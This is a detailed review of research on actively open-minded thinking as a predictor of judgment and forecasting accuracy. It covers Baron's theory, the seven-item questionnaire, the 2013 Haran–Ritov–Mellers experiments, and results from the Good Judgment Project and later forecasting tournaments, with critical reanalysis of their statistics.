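# Barbara Mellers and actively open-minded thinking as a predictor of good judgment

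## What actively open-minded thinking is and how it came to be measured

Barbara Mellers is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies judgment and forecasting. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and giving it fair weight. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) claimed that people who score high on a short AOT questionnaire gather more information before making an estimate, and so estimate more accurately. Mellers and her colleagues also gave the questionnaire to forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the team that she and Philip Tetlock led in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015.

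The idea is older and comes from Jonathan Baron, another Pennsylvania psychologist, now retired. Baron also founded and first edited *Judgment and Decision Making*, the journal that published the 2013 paper, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Jonathan Baron* profile.

### Baron's account of thinking

Baron first set out the theory in a 1985 book, *Rationality and Intelligence*. Haran and colleagues cite a later statement of it, his essay on education *Why teach thinking?* (1993). There, Baron defines thinking as a mental activity that resolves doubt about what to do, believe or want. Thinking consists of search and inference. People search for possibilities (candidate answers to the question), evidence (whatever bears on the strength of a possibility) and goals (the standards they judge by). In inference, they use the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light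 of the goals.

Baron's example in *Thinking and Deciding* is a student with room for one elective course. A friend recommends a course on the rise and fall of the Soviet Union, which gives the student a possibility. The friend enjoyed it but mentions a lot of reading and a twenty-page paper, which are evidence. Thinking of the computer-science assignments already on the calendar, the student realises that an easier course would be welcome, a goal that was not in mind when the thinking began. The student tentatively drops the Soviet course, remembers another on American history since the Second World War, and looks for someone who has taken it. Search and inference alternate in no fixed order, and the value of the evidence depends on the goals. For example, a car's weight counts in its favour for a buyer who cares about safety and against it for one who cares about mileage.

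Forecasting fits the same scheme. The possibilities are the outcomes that might occur, and the main goal is to make beliefs match the evidence.

Thinking can go wrong because people search too little. Baron (2018) argues in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* that this is generally true when search is warranted. His main evidence is that people who search more do better at school and in forecasting. This evidence is indirect, since those people may also differ from others in other ways.

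People also think poorly when they favour an answer they already lean towards. Baron calls this myside bias, a term he took from the psychologist David Perkins. Perkins and his colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on disputed questions, such as whether more money for public schools would significantly improve teaching and learning. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the researchers pressed them to try harder, they came up with very few new arguments for their own side and many for the other, which showed that they had the knowledge but had not looked for it. The bias affects inference as well as search. Lord, Ross and Lepper found in 1979 that people who read the same mixed evidence on the death penalty ended up further apart than they had started, because each camp responded more to the evidence on its own side. The bias can also support unflattering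 beliefs, as in Baron's example of depressed people who read events as proof that bad outcomes are their fault.

Several experiments point to a remedy. Koriat, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found in 1980 that people were less prone to unjustified extreme confidence when they had to think of reasons on the other side. Baron writes that, across studies of this type, asking people for reasons in favour of their answer made no difference "because that is what people do anyway". The name includes "actively" because, as the University of Pennsylvania column *Talk About Teaching* in Almanac puts it, "we must work actively against wishful thinking and bias toward pet possibilities".

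As a standard for good thinking, AOT covers how long to search, how fairly to treat the possible answers and how confident to be at the end. Baron and High (2019), in *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues indicating*, say that thinking should stop when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Searching is most useful when the thinker is unsure, the matter is important and there is a good chance of finding something. It is wasted if nothing it could turn up would change the answer. Confidence should depend on both the amount of evidence and its balance. The rule about when to stop makes the theory harder to test. An experimenter can easily count how many times a person looks for more information, but it is much harder to tell whether that person stopped at the right moment.

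### Intelligence, indecision and the enjoyment of thinking

Psychologists usually distinguish dispositions like AOT from intelligence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) list perceptual speed and working memory among the capacities behind IQ scores, but treat AOT as a cognitive style, meaning how a person typically thinks rather than how well they can think. Baron counts open-mindedness as part of intelligence because it helps people reach their goals, whatever those are. He also separates dispositions from capacities, though, so the difference is largely in terminology.

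In practice, cognitive ability and reflective style are harder to separate. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, and Baron reports that all the measures he knows of cognitive ability and reflective style correlate with one another. A researcher who attributes good judgment to open-mindedness therefore has to check that cognitive ability doesn't explain it. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) found in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the size of people's myside bias has very little to do with how intelligent they are, which is some reason to think that the check is worth making and that its result isn't obvious in advance.

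AOT allows people to hold opinions, and Baron's standard calls for high confidence when the evidence strongly favours one answer. People can even hold opinions they have never examined, since full examination is often not worth the effort, provided they know they haven't examined them and hold them tentatively. Stanovich and Toplak add that nobody should maximise flexibility of belief, because a person who did so might end up with "a pathologically unstable personality". They think more flexibility is better up to a point and worse beyond it. Most people are below that point, so a little more flexibility would be an improvement for them.

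Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which psychologists also measure by questionnaire. It differs from AOT because someone may love thinking hard but spend all of that effort defending a settled view. Haran and colleagues therefore expected AOT to predict information gathering better, since it concerns the use of evidence before a decision rather than a general desire for mental effort. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2017), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, put the typical correlation between the two at only about .20, so the measures share some 4% of their variation. They give the same figure for AOT and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Baron explains that the CRT mainly measures how much people think, whereas AOT mainly concerns the direction of their thinking. He still expects some overlap, because searching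 for evidence on both sides takes longer than searching on one, and because even a long search for support may turn up counter-evidence by accident.

### From the long questionnaire to seven items

Direction of thought is difficult to observe, but Baron's work suggested that researchers could instead ask people what they believe good thinking is. He argued that how people think depends partly on how they believe they ought to think. In a study of reasoning about abortion, he found that people prone to myside bias tended to rate one-sided thinking above two-sided thinking, even when it favoured the position opposite to their own.

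Keith Stanovich and Richard West built the first AOT questionnaire in 1997. They wanted it to cover reflectiveness rather than impulsiveness, the desire to act for good reasons, willingness to put off a conclusion, and willingness to seek information that might disprove one's beliefs. Some items were new, and others came from existing scales measuring traits such as flexible thinking, openness to ideas and values, dogmatism, and absolutism. Stanovich and West justified combining all the items into one score by analyzing the subscale totals and finding that a single component accounted for most of them. In their first studies, the score correlated with skill at evaluating arguments, even after they controlled for cognitive ability.

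In 1999 Sá, West and Stanovich added nine items to the questionnaire to measure what they called belief identification, the extent to which people treat their beliefs as part of who they are. One of these items begins "Certain beliefs are just too important to abandon", and agreeing with it lowers the score. By 2007 the questionnaire had 41 items.

Most studies using it had tested college students. For a general population, Baron chose and edited the items he thought most relevant and closest to his own theory, and Haran and colleagues report that the list was refined after further reliability testing. Baron later recalled adding some items of his own, but Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found all seven of the 2013 items in the 41-item scale, three of them worded slightly differently. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("Completely Disagree") to 7 ("Completely Agree"). Agreement with the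 last four statements indicates closed-mindedness, so the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting each from 8. The table gives the seven statements, some paraphrased, with one imaginary person's answers.

| Statement | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is a "sign of good character" to let an opposing argument convince one | 6 | 6 |
| 2. "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" | 7 | 7 |
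| 3. People should revise beliefs when new information or evidence comes in | 6 | 6 |
| 4. "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" | 2 | 6 |
| 5. "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" | 3 | 5 |
| 6. It is important to persevere in a belief even against evidence | 2 | 6 |
| 7. "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with one's established beliefs" | 1 | 7 |

The scored answers add up to 43, and dividing by seven gives a mean of 6.14. Reversing some statements also partly protects the scale from people who agree with whatever they read. Someone who answered 7 to every statement would get a mean of 3.57, slightly below the neutral point of 4.

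Most of the statements are about what people *should* do. Three use that word, the sixth is about what is important, and the first and fourth attach praise or blame to changing one's mind. None is about how respondents themselves think. A reference page for the scale, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, states, "It is not a measure of thinking itself." A high score means that a person endorses the standards, not necessarily that the person follows them.

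Baron and High offer some evidence that people who endorse actively open-minded thinking also act on it. They showed 100 adults pairs of political statements, only one of which acknowledged anything on the other side. People who scored higher on a later, ten-item version of the scale tended to show a stronger preference for trusting the statement with the acknowledgment, with a correlation of .36. In a second study of 100 adults, high scorers also tended to give lower ratings to sources who expressed unjustified certainty. Both studies tested how people judge others' thinking, though, and it is easier to notice a missing qualification in someone else's statement than in one's own opinion.

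Shortening the scale made it less consistent. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a scale's items go together, usually on a range from 0 to 1. Among 2,735 Finnish volunteers, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found an alpha of .83 for the 41 items and .61 for the seven, using the older wordings. Some drop is expected because alpha tends to rise with the number of items. But a less consistent scale is noisier, which tends to lower its correlation with anything else, including forecasting accuracy.

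### Scoring good judgment

To test whether open-mindedness predicts good judgment, researchers also need to score the judgment. They usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which measures squared error. In the version that runs from 0 to 2, the scorer takes the probability given to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any that did not, squares the differences and adds them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If it does not, the score is 1.125, nine times as bad. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores the maximum of 2.

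Squaring the errors penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 75% can expect an average score of 0.375 by saying so, and 0.5 by claiming certainty.

Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts, so a trait associated with accuracy correlates negatively with the score, and several papers report it that way. From here on, a positive correlation with accuracy always means that higher scores on the trait go with more accurate forecasts.

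Calibration is the match between people's stated confidence and the share of their answers that prove right. One way to test it is to ask for 80% confidence intervals, which are ranges that people think have an 80% chance of containing the true value. For the population of Finland, someone might answer "between 4 and 7 million". Over many such questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges contain the true value about eight times in ten. A person whose ranges contain it only five times in ten is overconfident.

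A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.42, while one who called every day correctly with certainty would score a perfect 0. Haran and colleagues similarly note that earlier attempts to train people out of overconfidence had modest success, which came from lowering people's confidence without making their answers more accurate.

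## The 2013 experiments on information search and accuracy

Haran and colleagues started from a common explanation of overconfidence, that people settle on the first answer that comes to mind and stop looking. If that is right, people who keep looking should do better, and a questionnaire that identifies them should predict accuracy. They tested this in three online studies of US adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each participant 50 cents.

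The experiments compared AOT with three main alternative predictors: need for cognition, grit, and maximizing. Earlier research had linked need for cognition to more accurate judgment. Grit is perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and maximizing is the habit of holding out for the best option rather than taking one that is good enough. Any of the three might plausibly keep a person searching for information, although earlier studies had found, surprisingly, that maximizers made less accurate predictions than people who settle for less.

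### Study 1: as many looks as people wanted

In the first study, 183 participants looked for four seconds at objects scattered on a screen, such as 47 balls in four colours or 42 mathematical characters of four kinds. They could then answer or look again with the objects rearranged. To answer, they named the most common type of object, said how confident they were, and gave an 80% confidence interval for the total number of objects. Everyone did four of these tasks and then filled in the questionnaires, which also covered general personality, worry and the CRT.

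Participants looked for information 5.7 times on average. They picked the right type 72% of the time and were 69% confident in these choices, so their confidence was about right. Their intervals were far too narrow and contained the true total only 52% of the time. Participants who looked more often chose more accurately (r = .415), and their intervals contained the true total more often (r = .311) without being any wider.

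AOT was the only one of the four styles that predicted both looking and accuracy. People who scored one point higher on the seven-point AOT scale looked about 22% more often, and on average got about 0.2 more of the four choices and 0.45 more of the four intervals right. These differences are modest, with AOT accounting for 6% of the variation in looking, 3% in choices and 8% in intervals. Age predicted looking better than AOT did, with older people looking more. Grit also predicted looking, but not significantly once the researchers controlled for age. AOT correlated .36 with need for cognition and .30 with the CRT, both above the .20 typical elsewhere.

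The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable's link to an outcome runs through a third variable. They followed a 1986 procedure by Reuben Baron (not the Baron of AOT) and David Kenny, which goes in steps:

1. Check that AOT predicts accuracy.
2. Check that AOT predicts the number of looks.
3. Predict accuracy from AOT and looks together, which in effect compares people with different AOT scores who looked equally often.

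If looks still predict accuracy in the last step and AOT's coefficient has shrunk, the result is consistent with AOT working partly through looking. Researchers call the mediation full if AOT's coefficient is no longer statistically significant, and partial if it still is.

Haran and colleagues found that information search fully mediated AOT's link to accuracy for the choices and partially mediated it for the intervals. Both results held after they controlled for age and CRT score. The published figures imply that AOT's standardised coefficient for choices fell from about .18 to .08 once search was included, so search accounts for a little over half of the link. For intervals, the coefficient fell from about .28 to .22, which leaves more than three-quarters of the link unexplained.

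### Study 2: a fixed number of looks

High scorers in Study 1 might have collected more evidence, made better use of it, or both. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave 220 new participants the same tasks in a second study but took away the choice of when to stop. They randomly assigned participants to see each display two, five or eight times (five was the median in Study 1). If high scorers use evidence better, they should still have done better in this study.

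Neither AOT nor any other trait significantly predicted choices or intervals. Haran and colleagues concluded that people with high AOT scores had done better in Study 1 because they gathered more information, rather than because they used it better.

However, failing to find a link is weak evidence that there isn't one. The largest t value for any trait (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.69. In a sample of 220, that corresponds to a correlation of about .11, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches .24. The researchers did not report the t value for AOT, which may have been smaller, but the results could be compatible with a link as strong as the .18 for choices in Study 1. They also did not test whether the link was weaker in Study 2 than in Study 1.

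The task also left little room for open-mindedness to matter because participants, as the researchers acknowledge, knew nothing about the displays beforehand and so had no belief to revise. Yet most of the seven statements on the AOT scale concern changing one's mind or taking account of contrary evidence, and none mentions looking for more of it. High scorers might well weigh evidence better when it contradicts something they already believe, but Study 2 could not have detected this.

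Study 2 assigned the number of looks at random, so it is better evidence than Study 1 on whether looking more makes people more accurate. People chose correctly 61% of the time after two looks, 72% after five and 71% after eight. The researchers suggest that fatigue may explain why accuracy stopped rising. Extra looks made no difference to intervals, which had hit rates of 41%, 41% and 37%. The link between looking and good intervals in Study 1 may therefore be due more to the kind of person who chooses to look again, perhaps someone more careful or more interested, than to the looking. This weakens the case that search explains AOT's link with accuracy for intervals, where that link was strongest.

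### Study 3: predicting football games

The third study was closer to real forecasting. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten National Football League games from one week of the 2003 season. The researchers did not tell them which season it was, and nobody guessed it. For each game, participants saw the names of the two teams and could click a button to see up to ten facts, one at a time and in random order. The facts, which included the teams' records, recent results, rankings and injuries, were free to request but took time. This study also rewarded accuracy with $2 for each of the ten best forecasters, and gave everyone a one-in-fifty chance of $10.

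Participants asked for only 2.1 facts per game on average. They got 5.65 games right out of ten while being 71% confident, so they were overconfident by 14 percentage points. AOT was again the only style that predicted search. One more point on the seven-point scale went with about 0.6 more facts per game. (This assumes that the researchers added up the seven answers here instead of averaging them, since otherwise their coefficients do not fit their reported averages.)

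In four of the ten games, the team with the worse record won. Asking for more facts correlated with better predictions in the six games that the favourite won (r = .311) and with worse predictions in the four upsets (r = −.504). Haran and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups of games separately. AOT predicted accuracy when the favourite won. In the upsets, it was negatively associated with accuracy, though the association was just short of significance (p = .07).

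The table compares these results with those of Study 1. "Search" refers to looks in Study 1 and facts in Study 3. Some entries are approximate because they were calculated from the published coefficients and shares of explained variation.

| Outcome | AOT and search | Search and accuracy | AOT and accuracy | AOT and accuracy, search held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, commonest type | .25 | .42 | .18 | .08 |
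| Study 1, intervals | .25 | .31 | .28 | .22 |
| Study 3, favourite won | .23 | .31 | .21 | .14 |
| Study 3, upset | .22 | −.50 | −.13 | −.02 |

When the games are split by result, a correct prediction means backing the favourite in games the favourite won and the underdog in upsets. Anything that leads people to back favourites will therefore look like skill in the first group and error in the second. The two accuracy results largely come from one such tendency, which is that people with higher AOT scores more often backed the team with the better record (r = .217). The number of facts they had asked for fully accounted for this link.

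Forecasters cannot know in advance which games will be upsets, so the most useful figure would be the correlation between AOT and accuracy over all ten games. Haran and colleagues do not report this correlation, but it can be estimated from their published figures because each person's total score is the sum of their scores on the upsets and on the other games. The estimate is about .05, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 200. A similar calculation suggests that people who asked for more facts did slightly worse overall, with a correlation of about −.16.

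The researchers say in a footnote that four upsets in ten games is consistent with the league's historical average, so the week does not appear to have been unusual. They argue that relying on information should improve predictions as long as the information is at least somewhat predictive, which is reasonable in the long run. Someone who always picked the team with the better record would have got six games right (calculated here, not reported in the paper), compared with five expected from tossing a coin and the participants' actual 5.65. But an advantage of one game in ten is too small to show up reliably in a single week, and a different set of ten games might have given a different overall correlation. Study 3 is good evidence that open-minded people ask for more information and follow it, but it provides little evidence that they predict football better.

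### Weaknesses of the design

The researchers chose their predictors by stepwise regression, which first adds the variable that improves the prediction most, then the next best, and stops when no other variable helps significantly. This method tends to exaggerate the strength of the variable it selects first, because it uses the same data to select the variable and to test it. It can also hide another variable that predicts nearly as well. AOT and need for cognition overlap, so once AOT is in the equation, need for cognition can add only what AOT leaves unexplained. The paper reports coefficients only for variables that entered a significant model, which makes it hard to tell how close the other variables came. But AOT was selected first in both studies that let people search, with different tasks and different participants, so the result was probably not a fluke. The Society for Judgment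 and Decision Making (2013) posted the data from all three studies alongside the paper, so readers can check the analysis.

A larger problem is that the researchers did not manipulate open-mindedness. The mediation analysis is valid only if no unmeasured trait affects both search and accuracy, and conscientious participants could easily search longer, answer more carefully and also agree that people should consider the evidence. Participants also completed the AOT scale after the tasks, so searching may have influenced their answers on the scale.

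The small payments make it hard to distinguish searching well from searching a lot. When to stop depends partly on the drawbacks of searching, which for Baron include time pressure and any unpleasantness in the search itself. Study 1 paid workers a flat 50 cents and nothing for accuracy, so a worker who looked twice and moved on may have stopped at a sensible point. Judging by Study 2, one who looked eight times may have gained nothing by it.

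Haran and colleagues also report that high scorers were less overconfident, "though not via reduced confidence", whereas earlier training methods had mostly just made people less sure of themselves. In Study 3, the researchers calculated overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, and AOT had no significant link with confidence. When the favourite won, an extra point on the scale went with about five percentage points less overconfidence, because high scorers were right more often. In upsets, AOT did not predict overconfidence. The overconfidence result is therefore mostly the accuracy finding in another form, and it too depends on whether the favourite won.

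### Later laboratory tests

Research on dogmatism, a trait that the first AOT questionnaire also drew on, offers the closest parallel to the search result. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* describes two studies in which people made a decision and could then seek further information. More dogmatic people sought less of it, although their initial decisions were just as accurate and they were just as confident in them. This fits the view that closed-mindedness reduces search even when it doesn't impair judgment of the evidence at hand. The effect was small, with dogmatism accounting for about 1% of the variation.

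Gürçay and Baron (2016), in *The Use of Alternative Reasons in Probabilistic Judgments*, studied questions that people answer from memory. They asked 131 people 20 almanac questions with three possible answers each. Participants gave a probability for each answer and wrote down their reasons. They answered all the questions twice. Scores on an 11-item AOT scale correlated .31 with accuracy in the first round and .21 in the second. One of the added items is that people should search actively for reasons why their beliefs might be wrong, which is closer to the behaviour Haran and colleagues had measured.

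These participants had no outside information to collect, so AOT can evidently predict accuracy without such a search. Unlike the participants in Study 2 from 2013, they could have a favourite answer from the start and then think of reasons against it. The link with overconfidence also differed. High scorers were less overconfident (correlations of −.28 and −.21) and gave lower probabilities to their preferred answers. Gürçay and Baron suggest that AOT may help by reducing extreme confidence, which would be most useful on hard questions, where the preferred answer is often wrong.

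They also tried to observe open-minded thinking directly, by counting the reasons participants wrote against their preferred answer or in favour of another. This count did not correlate significantly with the AOT scale, which measures how far people endorse such thinking, or with accuracy across all the questions. In *The use of alternative reasons in probabilistic judgment*, Baron and Gürçay-Morris (2023) likewise found no correlation between the two measures, though higher AOT scores went with lower overconfidence in two of their three studies.

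The same research programme provides some of the experimental evidence that the 2013 studies lacked. When Baron and Gürçay-Morris made people think of alternative reasons, their overconfidence fell. A short online course in AOT also reduced overconfidence compared with a control group, and it raised questionnaire scores and the number of counter-arguments people wrote. Gürçay and Baron found that such a course improved accuracy significantly only on questions whose answers people did not know. The improvement across all questions was not significant.

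*The Use Of Alternative Reasons In Probabilistic Judgment* (2018), a doctoral dissertation that Baron supervised, describes an experiment in which considering alternatives neither improved accuracy nor reduced overconfidence on questions with numerical answers. An earlier version of the online course did not improve accuracy either. The talk, the dissertation and the later paper seem to draw on some of the same experiments, so they should not count as three independent replications.

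Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) provide independent support in *Individual differences in overconfidence*. They measured the same people's overconfidence in several forms, across several tasks and at different times, and found a stable common core that correlated significantly with AOT, among other traits. They also found that traits generally predicted overconfidence because they were related to either confidence or accuracy, so two traits can predict it equally well for different reasons. Researchers still disagree about how stable overconfidence is, since some measures of it barely correlate with one another, and whether AOT predicts it may depend on the measure.

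## Open-mindedness in the forecasting tournaments

Researchers can separate skill from luck in a forecasting tournament that runs for years, but a week of football games is too short for that. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams forecast the same world events. The Good Judgment Project (GJP) beat the other four in each of the first two years. Its volunteers filled in the seven-item actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale as part of a two-hour set of tests.

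### The first two years

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues used the tournament results to find what distinguishes accurate forecasters. IARPA chose the 199 questions, which included whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise each forecast until the question closed. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. The analysis covers the 743 people who took part in both years of the tournament and made at least 30 forecasts.

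Forecasters who choose their own questions can earn good Brier scores by picking easy ones, so the researchers standardised the scores within each question to compare each forecaster with others who had answered it. Those who did well on some questions tended to do well on others (Cronbach's alpha was .88), so there was a stable skill for AOT to predict.

AOT did predict it, but less well than most of the other measures.

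| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | .49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | .30 | 9% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | .30 | 9% |
| Raven's matrices (visual reasoning puzzles) | .23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | .20 | 4% |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | .17 | 3% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | .15 | 2% |
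| AOT scale | .10 | 1% |
| Describing oneself as a "fox" | .09 | 1% |
| Low need for closure | −.03 to .03 | under 1% |

In Tetlock's terms, foxes draw on many small ideas, while hedgehogs explain as much as they can with one big one. Need for closure, the wish to reach a conclusion quickly, was practically unrelated to accuracy. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, so the correlations of those two with accuracy reflect causal effects. The other correlations might reflect other differences between the forecasters.

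A correlation of .10 means that AOT accounts for about 1% of the differences in accuracy. If two forecasters are picked at random, the one with the higher AOT score will be more accurate about 53% of the time, while the one with the higher score on Raven's matrices will be more accurate about 57% of the time. Both figures assume bell-shaped distributions. With 743 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AOT correlation runs from about .03 to .17, so the link is probably real but could be even weaker.

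Mellers and colleagues describe AOT as the only one of their three measures of open-mindedness that significantly predicted accuracy, but its correlation with accuracy was barely larger than the fox question's. The test statistic they report for AOT implies a correlation closer to .09, the same as for the fox question, and a correlation of that size would normally be significant in a sample this large. Their abstract also lists open-mindedness beside inductive reasoning in describing the best forecasters, although reasoning's correlation with accuracy was more than twice as large.

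### What might hide a stronger link

The AOT scale had an alpha of .65 in this sample, and the accuracy scores had one of .88. The usual correction for noise in the two measures divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

.10 / √(.65 × .88) = .10 / .756 ≈ .13

Even a perfectly consistent questionnaire would therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. Anyone choosing forecasters also has to use the actual questionnaire, so the relevant figure for them is .10.

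The forecasters also differed little in open-mindedness. They averaged 5.91 out of 7 on the AOT scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.6. Nobody scored below the neutral point of 4, so the tournament provides no evidence about how people who, on balance, reject open-minded thinking would forecast. If the standard deviation in the general public were 1.5 times as large, the standard correction for a restricted range would raise the correlation of .10 to about .15. The true spread might be larger or smaller, so this is only an illustration. The correction also wouldn't necessarily raise AOT's rank in the table, because intelligence had a restricted range too: the volunteers scored well above average on Raven's matrices.

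### Open-mindedness and updating

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated .22 with an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and about .12 with political knowledge, which are also predictors of accuracy. In a regression that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, AOT was no longer a statistically significant predictor of accuracy, but intelligence and knowledge still were.

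Mellers and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that allows for mediation. In this model, AOT kept a small direct path to accuracy (.07, p = .03, confidence interval .01 to .13). This result conflicts less with the earlier regression than it appears to, because an effect of this size is close to the threshold of significance and the regression had complete data for only 593 people.

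The researchers also tested whether forecasters with high AOT scores were more accurate because they updated more often. The indirect path through updating was .03 and not significant (p = .10). AOT was barely correlated with how often forecasters updated (r = .05), so frequent updating could not explain much of the high scorers' advantage.

This differs from the 2013 experiments, in which information search accounted for part of AOT's link with accuracy. But updating is different from searching, since a forecaster might read ten articles about Syria and leave the forecast at 20%, or lower it every week without reading anything because the deadline is nearer. The tournament's closest measure to search was the time people spent on a question before forecasting, and its correlation with AOT was also only .05. The tournament therefore doesn't support the 2013 explanation, although it did not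 test it directly.

The table also overstates the benefit of updating. The researchers averaged the scores of all the forecasts a person made on a question, and later forecasts are usually easier because more is known by then. People who revised often therefore had more of these easier forecasts in their average. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, as they had expected, while the other associations remained.

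Mellers and colleagues believe that AOT helps because it is associated with better norms of thinking. This explanation is plausible, but it nearly restates what the questionnaire covers, and they had no separate measure of how people reasoned.

### The portrait of the superforecaster

After each season, GJP put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), a companion paper from the project, reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If their first success had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. The paper attributes their performance to cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and enriched environments, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly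 created". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions. They may have done so partly because of the teammates they had, and not only because they were open-minded.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book *Superforecasting* made open-mindedness central to the public picture of superforecasters. According to the book, they see beliefs as "hypotheses to be tested, not treasures to be protected". *Predicting with Positivity* (Antonio, 2024), a master's project that Mellers supervised, quotes this line and charts superforecasters' answers to each AOT item. In the charts for the first three years, 95% chose 6 or 7 for the statement that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. They agreed with one another much less about intuition, with only 31%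 choosing 1 or 2 for the statement that it is the best guide in making decisions.

The seven items in these charts average about 6.03 when the last four are reversed. The 743 forecasters in the 2015 analysis, which left out the superforecasters, averaged 5.91. The difference of 0.12 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

A correlation of .10 between AOT and accuracy would produce a gap of this size. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, so people selected for accuracy should exceed the average on AOT by a tenth of that, or 0.24 standard deviations. On this scale that is about 0.15 points, for an expected mean of 6.06. Selecting an extreme group makes a weak correlation visible as a difference in averages, but the groups still overlap almost completely. About four in ten superforecasters would score below the average forecaster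 on AOT. By the same calculation, superforecasters should exceed other forecasters on Raven's matrices by more than half a standard deviation.

The estimate of 6.03 is rough. Antonio notes that the first year's data did not separate superforecasters from other participants, which may have lowered the figure. GJP gave its tests before each season, so some people may have already known they were superforecasters when they answered, which could have changed how they described good thinking.

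The charts for the fourth year look wrong. They show that 39% of superforecasters chose 6 or 7 for the statement that one should disregard conflicting evidence, while 94% chose 6 or 7 for the statement that people should consider it. Antonio interprets the change as a shift towards intuition and experience, but more likely someone had already reversed part of the data before it reached the charts.

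*Superforecasting* accurately describes superforecasters as strong believers in open-minded thinking, but the forecasters they beat also endorse it strongly. Readers may easily mistake a trait that the best forecasters share for one that sets them apart. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes an informal poll of 30 Twitter users, 40% of whom picked open-mindedness as the strongest correlate of accuracy, ahead of intelligence, subject knowledge and the size of people's updates. Fewer than 20% picked the correct answer, the size of updates.

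### Later tournaments and a second look at the data

In 2017 IARPA began the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), in which three research groups combined human forecasts with machine models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed one group's forecasters over two seasons. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and unpaid volunteers, of whom 326 made at least five forecasts. Scores on an eight-item AOT scale correlated .15 with accuracy on the measure most like GJP's, and .20 and .18 on two measures that also allowed for how early people made their forecasts. Need for cognition correlated with accuracy about as strongly (.14 to .17), so the first-season results give little reason to prefer AOT to a general liking for thought as a predictor.

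In the second season, in 2019, the researchers paid 547 Mechanical Turk workers to make forecasts and offered them 398 questions. AOT now correlated .00, .04 and .02 with the three measures of accuracy. A number-series completion test correlated .30 with accuracy, so the workers' accuracy was at least partly predictable. AOT may have failed to predict it because the AOT scale was unreliable, with an alpha of only .24.

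Such a noisy scale would greatly weaken any correlation but might not eliminate it. If nothing else had changed, the drop in alpha from .64 to .24 would have reduced the first season's correlation of .15 to about .09, just outside the 95% confidence interval around .00 (−.08 to .08). On the second measure, the expected correlation falls from .20 to .12, just inside the interval around .04. So noise alone might explain the result, or AOT might predict less well among people who forecast for pay. The low alpha could also mean that many workers answered carelessly, in which case their scores would be a poor measure of open-mindedness.

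Another result from the same season is hard to interpret. Himmelstein and colleagues credited cognitive style with about a quarter of the variation that all their predictors explained together, although AOT was the only measure of style that season. This can happen if AOT predicts accuracy only after controlling for other traits. Because the scale was so unreliable, though, any conclusions from this result should be tentative.

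Atanasov and Himmelstein examined all four seasons of GJP, using only people who had worked alone so that teammates could not make up for a forecaster's closed-mindedness by pointing out contrary evidence. Among the 379 forecasters with AOT scores, the correlation with accuracy was again .10, just short of conventional significance. One of their tables gives the correlation the opposite sign from their text and another table, but their discussion makes clear that higher AOT went with better accuracy. The data overlap with those of the 2015 paper, so this is a check on the earlier result rather than an independent replication.

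| Forecasters | Number | Alpha of AOT scale | AOT and accuracy | Intelligence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJP, first two years | 743 | .65 | .10 | .22 |
| GJP, four years, working alone | 379 | .64 | .10 | .27 |
| HFC volunteers | 326 | .64 | .15 to .20 | .20 to .22 |
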